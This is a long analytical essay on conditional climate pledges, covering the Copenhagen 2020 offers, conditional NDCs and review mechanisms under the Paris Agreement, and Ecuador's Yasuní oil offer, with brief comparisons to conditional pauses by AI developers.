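Norway's lower and higher targets were both the largest offered. It would cut emissions to 30 per cent below 1990 levels, or to 40 per cent below if the major emitters agreed on cuts in line with a 2°C limit. Even the lower target assumed that Norway could keep using international carbon markets, and the Climate Change Authority noted that Norway planned to buy reductions abroad. Norway could meet part of a higher target by paying for reductions elsewhere, so the extra ten percentage points need not have required much change at home. The major emitters did not reach the agreement Norway had asked for in time, and the targets that governments set under the Paris Agreement were for the years after 2020.

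Canada's condition was the easiest to check, because it tied the 17 per cent target to American legislation and anyone can find out whether Congress has passed a law. Congress never passed the legislation, and President Obama pursued the American target through regulation under his existing powers, so Canada's clause had no statute to refer to. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol but kept the 17 per cent target. Unlike the other conditions, Canada's could have lowered its target as easily as raised it, depending on the strength of the American law.

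### How the offers for 2020 ended

Li, Meng, Hubacek and colleagues (2024) provide the fullest comparison of results in *Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets*, which tracks carbon dioxide emissions in 34 countries. They count emissions inside each country, so their conclusions can differ from those of governments that also count purchased credits, carried-over units or other gases. They list Japan as having missed its target, presumably the 25 per cent cut it announced around Copenhagen, since the study covers targets from that time. The table combines their findings with the terms of each offer.

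| Offer | Unconditional level | Conditional level | Condition | Judge | Final target | Result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% from 1990 | 30% | Comparable cuts by developed countries, adequate action by developing ones | EU institutions | 20% | About 31% below 1990 |
| Australia | 5% from 2000 | Up to 15%, or 25% | Global action on track for 510–540 ppm, or for 450 ppm | Government, with advice from the Climate Change Authority | 5% | Missed on domestic CO2; "on track" in 2015 by its own accounting |
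| New Zealand | None until 2013, then 5% from 1990 | 10–20% | A 2°C agreement, comparable effort, rules on land use and carbon markets | Government | 5% | Not among the 34 countries |
| Japan | None | 25% from 1990 | Agreement among the major economies | Government | 3.8% from 2005 | Missed the Copenhagen target on domestic CO2 |
| Norway | 30% from 1990 | 40% | Major emitters agree on cuts in line with 2°C | Government | 30% | Missed on domestic CO2 |
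| Canada | None; 17% from 2005, tied to US law | No higher level | Enactment of a US target | In effect, the US Congress | 17% | Missed on domestic CO2 |

The table contains six conditional levels, counting Australia's two separately and New Zealand's range as one. None took effect. By May 2014 only three developed countries had sent the UNFCCC new information about their targets since the original list. Japan had lowered its target, New Zealand had added its 5 per cent target, and Kazakhstan had changed its base year.

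Countries had a mixed record on their unconditional targets. The EU beat its 20 per cent target, while Australia and Norway missed their own on domestic carbon dioxide. Li and colleagues found that 22 of the 34 countries met their targets and 12 missed them, although 7 of the 22 did so while the emissions from producing their imports grew. Comparing 22 out of 34 with none out of six would be unfair, because most of the 34 are EU members that shared one pledge, and because meeting a target is different from activating an offer. The comparison also gives little evidence about whether a promise caused the cuts. Tsinghua University (2024), summarising the same research, attributes success mainly to cleaner energy, especially the move away from coal, and to greater efficiency. Where countries failed, population growth and rising consumption had usually outpaced efficiency gains.

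Other governments could check whether Australia was on course to meet its unconditional target. Before the 2015 session on Australia, China and Brazil asked how it would cut emissions by 5 per cent when it projected higher emissions in 2020 than in 2000. According to UNFCCC's *Summary report on the multilateral assessment of Australia* (2015), the Australian ambassador replied that the country was on track and described the fund it would use to pay for reductions. China had also asked what "international action" meant for the conditional 15 and 25 per cent targets, six years after Australia offered them.

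## Conditional targets under the Paris Agreement

Most of the offers for 2020 came from rich countries that wanted others to cut emissions as well. Under the Paris Agreement, conditional pledges usually come from poorer countries that want help paying for their cuts. Most of these targets are for 2030, so there is no final record yet of how many countries met them. The available projections, aid figures and surveys do not settle whether support has led to extra cuts.

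### Two targets in one plan

Countries that attach conditions to their NDCs usually divide them into a cut they will make with their own money and a further cut that depends on foreign support. In September 2022 Indonesia raised its target without support from 29 to 31.89 per cent and its target with support from 41 to 43.20 per cent. This narrowed the gap between the two targets from 12 percentage points to just over 11.

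The conditional share of other governments' targets varied widely, according to a country-by-country list compiled by Aklin and colleagues. The Democratic Republic of the Congo promised a cut of 21 per cent, of which only 2 points were unconditional. Cabo Verde promised 24 per cent, of which 18 points were unconditional. Côte d'Ivoire promised about 30 per cent alone and almost 99 per cent with support. The Bahamas and Dominica made their whole targets conditional. A few countries attached conditions to particular projects, such as Antigua and Barbuda's goal that all new vehicles sold should be electric by 2030.

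Some headline targets do not separate conditional from unconditional measures. Cameroon's 35 per cent covers both, and Cambodia wrote only that "the majority" of its targets needed international support. Readers cannot tell from these statements alone which cuts each government would still owe if no money came.

A few conditions go beyond aid. Mexico offered to cut emissions by 25 per cent alone, and by 40 per cent if it got more finance and technical cooperation and there was a well-functioning international carbon market. No single donor could meet those conditions, because a carbon market needs many governments to take part. North Korea made 36 percentage points of its 52 per cent target depend on "international cooperation", which could mean almost anything.

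### Cuts from a forecast

The EU and Australia measured their 2020 cuts against emissions in a past year. Indonesia and many other developing countries measure theirs against a baseline, often called "business as usual", which is a forecast of emissions without new climate policies. Indonesia's plan put its emissions at 1,334 million tonnes in 2010 and forecast 2,869 million tonnes for 2030. The 2022 targets are roughly as follows:

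| | Cut below the forecast | Emissions in 2030 (million tonnes) | Change from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | none | 2,869 | +115% |
| Unconditional target | 31.89% | 1,950 | +46% |
| Conditional target | 43.20% | 1,630 | +22% |

Both targets allow emissions to rise, which is reasonable for a country still growing out of poverty. Measuring against a forecast is one way to credit the country for slowing that rise. But the forecast of 2,869 can't be checked, because nobody will ever observe Indonesia's emissions without climate policies.

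If the forecast was 20 per cent too high, emissions without new policies would have reached about 2,390 million tonnes, and the unconditional target would require a cut of 18 per cent instead of 32. Indonesia could then report that it had met its target in full, even though much of the apparent cut would be a forecasting error. Any government that writes its own baseline has some incentive to forecast fast growth, though it may not act on it.

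An error in the baseline matters even more for the conditional part of a target, because donors are supposed to pay for it. Indonesia's extra cut is about 320 million tonnes a year. Donors who pay for it assume the country would otherwise emit 1,950 million tonnes a year. If cheap solar power and slower growth would have brought emissions down to 1,800 million anyway, nearly half of the cut they paid for would have happened without them.

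### The price of the conditions

Pauw, Castro, Pickering and Bhasin, who found support conditions in 136 of the 168 first-round plans, also compared the cost of those plans with the money on offer. They wrote in Devpolicy that the 100 billion dollars a year promised by developed countries would cover the full cost of the entirely conditional NDCs, but only about 23 per cent of the cost of the partly conditional ones, even if donors spent every dollar on those. This implies that the partly conditional plans would cost around 435 billion dollars a year. The researchers urged countries to produce more credible cost estimates and to specify the kinds of support they needed, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

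A support condition without a price has no clear trigger. A donor who wanted to activate a country's higher target would not know how much to pay. The country can always say that the support was too small or of the wrong kind, and the donor can say that it paid. Both may be sincere, and the Paris Agreement appoints nobody to decide between them.

Poorer countries attach conditions to their pledges more often, and the least developed countries and small island states do so more than most. But in nearly every income group, more countries had received climate aid than had asked for support in their NDCs, and the difference was largest among upper-middle-income countries. Some governments therefore received aid without making a conditional pledge, which makes it doubtful that the conditions determined who received aid.

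Pauw and his colleagues thought that conditions could be a "foothold for equity". Many of the countries that set them have contributed little to global emissions, and the Agreement commits richer countries to helping them. A conditional target specifies the emissions cut a country would make with that help, so a donor can see what its money is supposed to achieve. They also warned that conditions could become the Agreement's weak point. If rich countries do not pay, a good part of the promised cuts will lapse without any developing country having broken its word.

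Fairness is a strong argument for paying but a much weaker one for leaving the amount blank, because a country with a good claim to help has every reason to say how much it needs. The researchers wanted requests for support to come with feasible investment plans, and they wanted most countries to have an unconditional core that included measures that cost nothing or save money. They also suggested that donors describe in their own NDCs what support they planned to give. I think that last idea would do the most for credibility, because each side's promise would then contain a figure that the other could check.

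### How much of the promised cut is conditional

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up the national plans (NDCs) each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. For the 2025 edition, *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025*, from the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency (PBL), gives projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carry out their NDCs in full. The higher figure assumes that countries meet only their unconditional targets, and the lower one assumes that they also meet their conditional targets. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported the same comparison in tonnes of emissions for 2030. PBL's *The new NDCs for 2035* gives a separate estimate for 2035, made after 104 of the 180 parties with an active NDC had submitted new targets for that year.

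| Estimate | Unconditional targets only | With conditional targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming this century (UNEP, 2025) | up to 2.5°C | up to 2.3°C | 0.2°C |
| Excess over a 2°C path in 2030 (UNEP, 2025) | 12 billion tonnes | about 10 billion tonnes | about 2 billion tonnes |
| Cut in world emissions, 2019 to 2035 (PBL) | 8–9% | 11–12% | about 3 points |

About two-thirds of the parties attach conditions, but on PBL's figures only roughly a quarter of the cut that governments have promised for 2035 is conditional. The likely reason is that China, the United States and the EU, which are among the largest emitters, did not make their Paris targets depend on aid, while many of the countries that did are small.

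UNEP's 2026 edition came out in October. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that fully delivering current pledges would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, compared with the 2025 level of 58.4 billion tonnes. These ranges probably run from unconditional to conditional targets. If so, the conditional targets would cut emissions by a further 1.8 billion tonnes or so in 2030 and about 2.3 billion in 2035, close to the earlier estimates.

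Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of UNEP's summary, puts emissions in 2035 about 6 billion tonnes above a path that would probably keep warming below 2°C, even if countries fully carry out their conditional targets. Without those targets, the excess would be over 8 billion tonnes. Support for the conditional targets would therefore close about a quarter of the gap, although the 2 billion tonnes saved would be small compared with world emissions. Rich countries would have to close much of the rest of the gap at home.

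These totals are rough. A week after UNEP's report, another UN assessment estimated that the latest pledges would cut emissions by just 6 per cent by 2035, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The two estimates differ by more than the conditional targets would add to the projected cut, probably because the assessments count from different years or treat some countries' pledges differently.

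### Progress towards the 2030 targets

There is better information about unconditional targets, at least for the G20, whose members produce about three-quarters of world emissions. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (Kizhakedath) found that seven G20 members would probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets with existing policies, while nine were off track or uncertain. The group's total emissions were heading for 2 billion tonnes above its targets, or as much as 4 billion if countries that beat their targets do not offset those that miss.

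The G20 may miss its unconditional pledges by as much as the emissions cuts promised in all the world's conditional pledges, or by twice as much. Unconditional pledges are easier to check than conditional ones, but governments can still miss them.

The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026), commenting on UNEP's 2026 edition, wrote that countries on track had typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. Such countries can meet their targets without doing anything new. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national climate policies, therefore ignores any target that allows more emissions than it expects under existing policies. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) shows that meeting every 2030 and 2035 target would, on this basis, lead to 2.6°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.7°C under current policies. UNEP's 2026 figures are similar, at 2.6°C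 and 2.8°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.

By September 2025, only 13 countries, together responsible for less than 1 per cent of world emissions, had updated their 2030 targets in the latest round, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* article on that year's edition. Nearly all the others kept the division between conditional and unconditional targets that they had set years earlier, regardless of how much support they had received since.

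### Whether support led to extra cuts

Some of the support did arrive. Developed countries had promised 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 but did not reach that amount until 2022. The UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), a draft decision from the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, welcomes the fact that they passed it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 "by a growing margin".

If meeting a condition automatically triggered the higher target, that money should have brought at least a few of those targets into force. There does not seem to be any published count of governments that declared a condition met and took on the larger cut as an obligation. The money may still have achieved something, since a loan can pay for a wind farm whether or not a minister announces that the conditional target now applies. But the available figures cover only funding and emissions, with no reliable data on the steps between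 them, such as whether the funding led a government to adopt its higher target.

The 100 billion dollars and the conditional targets were never agreed as a single deal, which is part of the difficulty. The finance goal dates from 2009, six years before the Paris Agreement, and covers adaptation, such as flood defences, as well as emission cuts. It does not assign amounts to countries or tie payments to particular targets. Donors can meet the goal and still leave most conditional plans short of money, and the cost estimates by Pauw and his colleagues suggest that this would happen.

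Even for a single country, it would be hard to tell how much the support reduced emissions. Suppose Indonesia received half the money it wanted and its emissions in 2030 were 37 per cent below the forecast, about midway between its two targets. It may have delivered half of the conditional cut in return for half of the support, but it could also have reached the same level without support because coal became expensive, or the forecast may have been too high. The national total would be the same in each case, so someone would have to examine individual projects to find out whether each power station closed because of a loan or would have closed anyway.

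Even that might not be enough, because governments can move money around within a budget. If a donor pays for a solar farm that the government had already planned as part of its unconditional target, the project adds no extra emissions cut unless the government spends what it saved on another project. The recipient may also have a reason to go slowly. Aklin and colleagues cite Jakob Svensson (2000), who argued that governments receiving foreign aid can gain by making little progress when progress would end the aid.

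World emissions totals are too uncertain to be useful at this scale. UNEP's estimate of 2025 emissions has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 billion tonnes, more than twice the size of all the conditional targets combined.

### How people abroad respond to conditional pledges

A conditional pledge might still be useful if it persuaded people in other countries to do more or to send money. Aklin and colleagues tested both possibilities in their ten-country online survey in October 2021, in the week before the Glasgow climate summit.

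In the first experiment, people said what cut their own country should promise before and after hearing of a foreign pledge. The researchers told everyone that countries needed to cut by 30 per cent on average by 2030, and they set the foreign pledge in relation to each person's first answer. Someone who had said 40 per cent would see one of five pledges, chosen at random:

- 30 per cent, whatever others do
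- 30 per cent, plus 10 more if others agree to the same
- 40 per cent, whatever others do
- 40 per cent, plus 10 more if others agree to the same
- 50 per cent, whatever others do

They then compared the second answers across the five groups, adjusting for differences in the first answers. Germany was excluded from this experiment because of a coding error.

Only the last pledge raised respondents' answers. The fourth, which has the same structure as the EU's offer of 20 per cent plus 10, did not. Whether respondents considered the foreign country similar to their own made no consistent difference. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people to trust a conditional offer more when it comes from a similar country.

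The second experiment is closer to the Paris Agreement's support conditions. Respondents chose which of two imaginary developing countries should have priority for financial and technical help. The countries differed in income, in who would monitor them, in their unconditional emissions cut (zero to 50 per cent), and in whether they offered another 10 percentage points in return for support. These features varied independently, so the researchers could compare pledges with the same total, such as an unconditional 30 per cent and an unconditional 20 per cent plus a conditional 10.

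Respondents mostly preferred the first country, which will cut by 30 per cent with or without the money, to the second, which will do more only if somebody pays. A hard-headed donor might choose the second, because the first does not need the money to make its cut. Making the last 10 points conditional reduced a country's chance of being chosen when ambition was low, and raised it only when the unconditional cut was already large. Few developing countries have pledges with a large unconditional part. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, has pledged 2 points unconditionally and 19 conditionally. On this evidence, countries that ask for help in this way may be putting off voters in the countries that would pay.

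In the third experiment, people chose between pledges for their own country. Making the last 10 points of the cut conditional on what other countries did raised support by around 5 percentage points when the total cut was large, but doing so lowered support when the total cut was small. The pattern was much the same in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, so governments there that promise little unconditionally may be making more of their pledges conditional than their citizens want.

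One reason to be careful with all three results is that many respondents may not have understood what a conditional pledge means. The survey tested this by describing a country that would cut pollution by 20 per cent, and by another 10 points if others acted, then asking how much it would cut if the others did nothing. There were two possible answers, and 68 per cent of respondents chose the right one, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. If everyone who was confused guessed at random, only about 36 per cent of respondents understood the question. The main results held among those who answered correctly, but on the same assumption nearly half of that group had guessed. Confusion of this sort usually makes effects look smaller than they are, so a conditional pledge might have larger effects, good or bad, among people who understand it.

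### From publics to governments and companies

Officials understand what a conditional pledge means. They can also ask the other side to explain its terms, as China did with Australia's offer, and they bargain over many things at once. Aklin and colleagues accept that conditional pledges might influence interest groups or policy specialists even if they don't move the public. Their findings apply to governments mainly through voters, most of whom never hear the details of a foreign climate plan.

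A working paper by Sam Rowan (2022), which Aklin and colleagues cite, suggests that a government's Paris pledge tends to be more ambitious if the countries it trades with have adopted more climate policies. More ambitious pledges by those countries do not seem to have the same effect. This fits the survey results fairly well, since both the governments and the people surveyed responded to something firmer than an offer. However, the finding is a correlation among countries that influence one another in many ways.

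The survey findings are much harder to extend from voters to AI companies. Respondents lost nothing by giving a generous answer, whereas a company that paused because a rival had promised to do the same could lose customers and its technical lead. Its executives would study the wording of the rival's promise and try to find out whether the rival had stopped. They might also be more forgiving of the condition than the respondents were, because they know how much a company could lose by pausing unconditionally.

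The finding that an unconditional pledge encourages others is the least likely to apply to AI, because a developer that stops on its own sets an example but also makes it easier for competitors to overtake it.

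## What the Paris review system does about unmet pledges

The Paris Agreement requires governments to report on their progress every two years and answer other governments' questions, but it has no penalty for missing a target and no body that decides whether a pledge's conditions have been met. Most governments eventually submit their reports, but there is much less evidence that reporting changes their emissions.

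### A new plan every five years

Under Article 4 of the Agreement, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last. The plans for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025. Chan and Yuen (2025), of the Grantham Research Institute, found that only 13 of the 195 parties submitted theirs on time. The UN climate secretariat then gave governments until September, and about 60 had submitted a plan by the end of that month, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns*.

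Anyone can see when a plan is late, but no official body rules on whether a plan is too weak. The Congressional Research Service list of conditional targets shows how loosely some governments interpret "progression". Jordan had promised a 5 per cent cut by 2030 on its own and 31 per cent with support, and its new plan gives the same two figures for 2035. Liberia also postponed its deadline by five years while keeping its targets at 10 per cent alone and 64 per cent with support, measured against almost the same baseline. Barbados used to promise a cut of 35 per cent below its forecast emissions without help, but its whole target for 2035 is conditional, so it no longer promises any particular cut if the money doesn't arrive. The sizes of its old and new targets are hard to compare because it also switched its baseline from a forecast to its 2008 emissions.

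Governments must state the base year and scope of a target and explain why they consider it fair. Chan and Yuen point out that governments must provide information on how they will carry out the target only "if available". Japan's cabinet approved a detailed plan on the day it submitted its NDC, while Singapore's NDC does not refer to any domestic law.

### Reports, reviewers and questions from other governments

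Article 13 requires governments to submit a biennial transparency report on their emissions and their progress towards their targets. Developed countries must also report the support they have given. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

Governments submitted these reports more punctually than their NDCs. UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025) gives the early figures for the reports. The COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the COP31 climate summit, gives the latest figures for both the reports and the NDCs.

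| | By the deadline | By 30 September 2025 | By mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New NDC, due 10 February 2025 | 13 | about 60 | 167 |
| First transparency report, due 31 December 2024 | 88 | 110 | 140 |

A team of experts then reviews each report. According to Icmeli's *Transparency Outlook*, a set of slides from the UN climate secretariat, the experts check whether the information is consistent, consider the country's progress towards its NDC, and identify improvements and training needs. They can therefore point out that a government is missing its unconditional target. But the rules that governments adopted in 2018 forbid them to judge whether a target, a country's policies or a donor's support is adequate. Reviewers of Indonesia's report could ask for missing figures on the aid it had received but could not rule that the aid was enough to bring its 43.2 per cent target into force.

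After the expert review, the government must answer questions from other governments, first online and then in a meeting. If its report is more than a year late, the secretariat arranges for it to take part anyway. By November 2026, experts had completed 112 reviews and 80 parties had taken part in the questioning. This process replaced the sessions at which China and Brazil questioned Australia about its 2020 targets, and it has the same weakness, since a government can give an unhelpful answer without having to do anything more.

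The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, published in October 2026, calls the first round of reporting a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that the public stage attracted far less attention from governments and civil society than planned. That is a serious shortfall because the only penalty for a bad review is embarrassment, which depends on people paying attention.

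### What the first stocktake changed

Under Article 14, governments also assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". The stocktake can show that the world's pledges add up to too little, but it doesn't identify which countries should have promised more or which donors should have paid.

The first stocktake ended in December 2023 with an agreement to move away from fossil fuels. Governments were then supposed to let the outcome inform their plans for 2035. The Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC) has said that, "at least regarding the date", this means a government must have submitted its plan after the stocktake finished. A plan written in 2022 and submitted in January 2024 would meet this date requirement.

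The effect on the plans' substance seems to have been small. In 2025, UNEP said the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle", as quoted by UN News. A year later, after the 2035 round had closed, Climate Action Tracker had not changed its projection of warming if governments met all their 2030 and 2035 targets. UNEP's 2026 report, in the summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, describes progress in several areas that the stocktake had singled out. But UNEP links this progress to the rapid spread of solar and wind power as well as to climate policies, both of which began before the stocktake.

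Governments have also disagreed about how to follow it up. Some expected later summits to take up its targets for cutting emissions, according to *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) from C2ES, an American climate policy institute. At COP31 in November 2026, the European Union threatened to walk out unless the main decision mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels, and the decision collapsed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, though their publisher, Third World Network, generally sides with developing countries in these disputes. Governments there also failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, which will go onto the next session's agenda. That guidance could have included instructions for countries to define their conditions and estimate their cost.

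### A committee that sends letters

Article 15 set up the compliance committee, which describes its work as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case when a party fails to submit an NDC or a mandatory report, or fails to take part in the questioning. It can also look into "significant and persistent" inconsistencies in a party's reports, but only with that party's consent. In July 2026 its members were still discussing what "significant and persistent" means.

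The committee can take up a missing or late NDC, but its rules bar it from considering the NDC's content when it does. Missing a target, even by half, is not a ground for opening a case. A government that files late may get a letter even if it comfortably beats its target.

The *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (PAICC, 2025) states that in April 2025 the committee found that 171 parties had not submitted a new NDC and 37 lacked at least one mandatory report. The committee opened 208 cases. Governments that replied cited shortages of staff and money, having no working system for counting emissions, changes of minister and, in some places, armed conflict. Many of these governments probably needed help more than punishment.

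By July 2026 the number of missing NDCs had fallen to 45, and 14 parties still owed a mandatory report. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) attributes the progress to the committee's work. The letters may well have helped, but governments also like to have something to announce at a summit, and 75 of the new NDCs arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included COP30 in Brazil. The totals don't show how many parties would have submitted without a letter.

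Twelve parties never replied. PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that members disagreed, as they had in March, about whether to name these parties, and postponed the decision to September.

The committee comes closest to dealing with support conditions when it checks whether developed countries have submitted their forecasts of future climate finance, which are due every two years. Its members disagree about which countries must submit them. Some would rely on how a country describes itself in its transparency report, and others on the list of donors annexed to the 1992 climate treaty. A developing country waiting for money can't use this procedure to find out how much it will get, and the committee has no power to decide how much would be enough.

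### What it cost the United States to leave

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It had also left in 2020, then rejoined within a few months under a new president. The Agreement imposes no fine or trade penalty on a country that leaves, and a country can rejoin by notifying the United Nations and waiting 30 days.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Climate Action Tracker put the effect of removing the American targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C. These figures measure the loss of the pledges, not the effect of American policy, which could have changed in the same way even if the country had stayed.

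The Agreement had 195 parties before the American departure and 194 in November 2026, so other countries did not follow. The departure also did not formally release any government from a promise to act if the United States did, because reciprocity conditions had become rare by then. Canada's offer for 2020, which followed whatever target the United States enacted, would have been exposed to such a withdrawal. The Paris design has the advantage of avoiding this exposure because governments dropped the kind of condition that AI developers now attach to a pause.

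The withdrawal may have done political harm that is not captured in these figures. C2ES lists it among the reasons agreement at the summits has become harder, but that harms every country, not the United States in particular. A government that wants to do less also has little need to leave the Paris Agreement. Canada and New Zealand are still parties, although Climate Action Tracker accuses them, along with the United States, of rolling back climate policy "at a staggering level".

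### Whether review changes what governments promise or do

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a simplified version of pledge and review in a laboratory game, published in 2016. Players chose a target for their group, pledged individual contributions and then decided what to pay. Review affected the targets and pledges more than the payments, and any increase in payments was small. The players did not answer to voters or courts, so the game may understate how much review can influence a government. Still, the result fits the Paris record, in which governments have been better at producing plans than at strengthening them.

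Review could also make governments promise less. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, studied how clear the national plans were. Of roughly 150 first-round plans, 32 set an absolute emissions target, 78 promised a cut from forecast emissions, 9 limited emissions relative to something else, such as the size of the economy, and 35 only listed policies and actions. Only the absolute targets have a clear effect on warming without further assumptions.

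Tørstad and Wiborg distinguish two sources of ambiguity. A government may not know how far it can cut emissions, or it may be vague on purpose. They found that ambiguous pledges tended to be less ambitious than precise ones, judged by the warming they implied. The pattern was stronger among democracies. One might have expected vague pledges to be inflated, since it is hard to catch anybody breaking them.

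Their explanation is that governments unsure of what they can deliver promise less, because they expect critics at home and abroad to notice if they fail. In a survey experiment in five democracies, support for a climate agreement depended more on how likely countries were to comply than on how ambitious the agreement was. Governments' caution is mildly encouraging about credibility, since it suggests that they take even unenforceable promises seriously, but cautious pledges, though easier to keep, do less to reduce emissions.

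The link between ambiguity and low ambition is only a correlation. A government with little interest in climate policy might write a short, vague and unambitious plan without thinking about reviewers at all. But if the explanation is right, it also suggests one reason governments attach conditions to their pledges. A government that fears missing a 40 per cent target can promise 20 per cent outright, make the other 20 depend on foreign support and still announce the larger figure.

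Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg's survey of climate negotiators and scientists linked the credibility of pledges mainly to the quality of a country's political institutions. Tørstad and Wiborg report that respondents also named pressure from civil society as one of the main reasons countries comply with their NDCs. The survey recorded experts' opinions about motives rather than what governments did, but it suggests that a critical review matters most in countries where campaigners, journalists and judges can use it.

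Some domestic courts can order governments to cut emissions, which the Paris committee cannot do. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, that the government had to cut emissions by 25 per cent between 1990 and 2020. Few countries have courts that are both willing to make such an order and likely to be obeyed, so the same UN report can have quite different consequences in different countries.

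### How much credit review deserves

The first argument for the Paris system is that projected warming has fallen. When governments adopted the Agreement in 2015, warming under existing policies was projected to reach just under 4°C this century. Ten years later, the projection was just under 3°C, according to a summary of UNEP's 2025 report by the research institute IISD (2025). The projection based on national pledges fell from 3–3.5°C to 2.3–2.5°C. UNEP cautioned that its methods had changed over the decade but still considered the fall significant.

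Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, argues that without cooperation through the United Nations, whose climate secretariat he runs, the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming instead of about 2.6°C. The lower figure depends on governments carrying out all their current pledges, which many are not on course to do. The higher figure is an estimate for a world without any UN climate cooperation, so it can't be checked by observation.

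Cheaper technology accounts for some of the improvement. UNEP's 2026 report notes that solar and wind power have repeatedly grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, though it also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. The effects of technology and policy are hard to separate, because subsidies in a few countries helped make solar panels cheap for everyone. World emissions are still rising over the longer run, but average growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief.

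The timing counts against giving the formal review system much of the credit. Climate Action Tracker's projection from current policies has barely moved since 2021, and the group describes climate action as having stalled for five years. The first stocktake ended in 2023, the first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024, and the committee opened its 208 cases in 2025. Most of the fall in projected warming therefore came before the main parts of the system had started to work. (UNEP's own estimate did drop from 3.1 to 2.8°C between its 2024 and 2025 editions, partly because of changes in method.)

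A defender of the Agreement could reply that governments set their policies knowing the reviews were coming, or that earlier reporting under the 1992 treaty had already begun to influence policy. The Agreement may also have helped in ways largely unrelated to review, for example by persuading investors that most governments would eventually restrict fossil fuels. These are reasonable arguments for the Agreement as a whole, but they give less support to the idea that reporting on a pledge makes a government keep it.

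The evidence is better that regular deadlines have built up institutions. UNEP found that climate laws and governance had improved significantly since 2015, and that the share of global emissions covered by pledges to reach net zero by about mid-century had risen from zero to about 70 per cent. The NDC gave Japan's cabinet a reason to update its climate plan in February 2025, though it might have done so that year anyway. By July 2026, 28 of the roughly 75 countries that may report at their discretion had submitted a transparency report.

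Those reports matter for conditional targets even though nobody uses them to rule on the conditions. Several governments told the compliance committee that they had no fully functional system for counting their emissions. Without one, a country cannot prove that it made an extra cut, and a donor cannot tell whether its money paid for one.

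## Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered at the United Nations to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park if other countries paid at least 3.6 billion dollars. That was half the revenue Ecuador would give up, according to a summary from the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the oil made up a fifth of the country's reserves. Like many NDCs, the offer was conditional on support, but Ecuador promised a complete halt at one site, which makes it closer to an AI pause than most climate pledges are. The money did not arrive, and extraction began in 2016. Ecuador's voters ordered an unconditional stop in 2023, but extraction was still going on three years later.

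### What donors would get for their money

The oil lies in three fields, Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT), under one of the most species-rich forests on Earth. Two indigenous groups live in the park without contact with outsiders. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which ran the trust fund, valued the oil at 7.2 billion dollars at 2007 prices in its *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013). Leaving it in the ground would have avoided 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Donors would have paid about 9 dollars a tonne, well below the €16 at which the European Commission then expected carbon to trade in 2020. The price per tonne actually avoided would have been higher, because other producers would have pumped some of the oil that Ecuador did not.

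Unlike most support conditions in NDCs, this one had a price, a bank account and a date. The terms come from UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, which was the contract with each donor, from a UNDP fact sheet, and from Mongabay's *An Analysis of the Historic Yasuní Fund Agreement* (2010), published by an environmental news site:

1. Donors pay into the fund, which opened in August 2010. Anyone giving at least 50,000 dollars receives a certificate for the same amount, which earns no interest and never expires.
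2. If contributions do not reach 100 million dollars by the end of 2011, Ecuador refunds them.
3. If they do, the fund pays for renewable energy projects in Ecuador. Income from those projects then pays for conservation and social programmes.
4. Contributions continue towards 3.6 billion dollars by 2023.
5. If the government ever decides to look for oil in the ITT fields, it owes certificate holders their money back.

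The refund in step 2 protected early donors against the risk that nobody else would pay. Step 5 was meant to protect them against a later government that wanted to drill, but having to repay donors was a weak deterrent. Ecuador was asking for half the value of the oil, so a government that collected the full 3.6 billion dollars, drilled and repaid everybody would still have kept the other half. It would also have had years of interest-free use of the donors' money. If oil prices rose, the gain from drilling would grow while the amount owed to donors stayed the same. Brent crude averaged about 72 dollars a barrel in 2007 and about 112 in 2012.

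According to Mongabay's analysis, it was also unclear whether Ecuador would have to return money that the fund had already spent, and without such a duty the certificates would hardly deter future governments from drilling. The donor contract promised face value, but "as shall be agreed between the Government and the Contributor", so some terms would still have to be negotiated after a default. Donors had more security while their money was in the bank than after it had been spent on hydroelectric plants.

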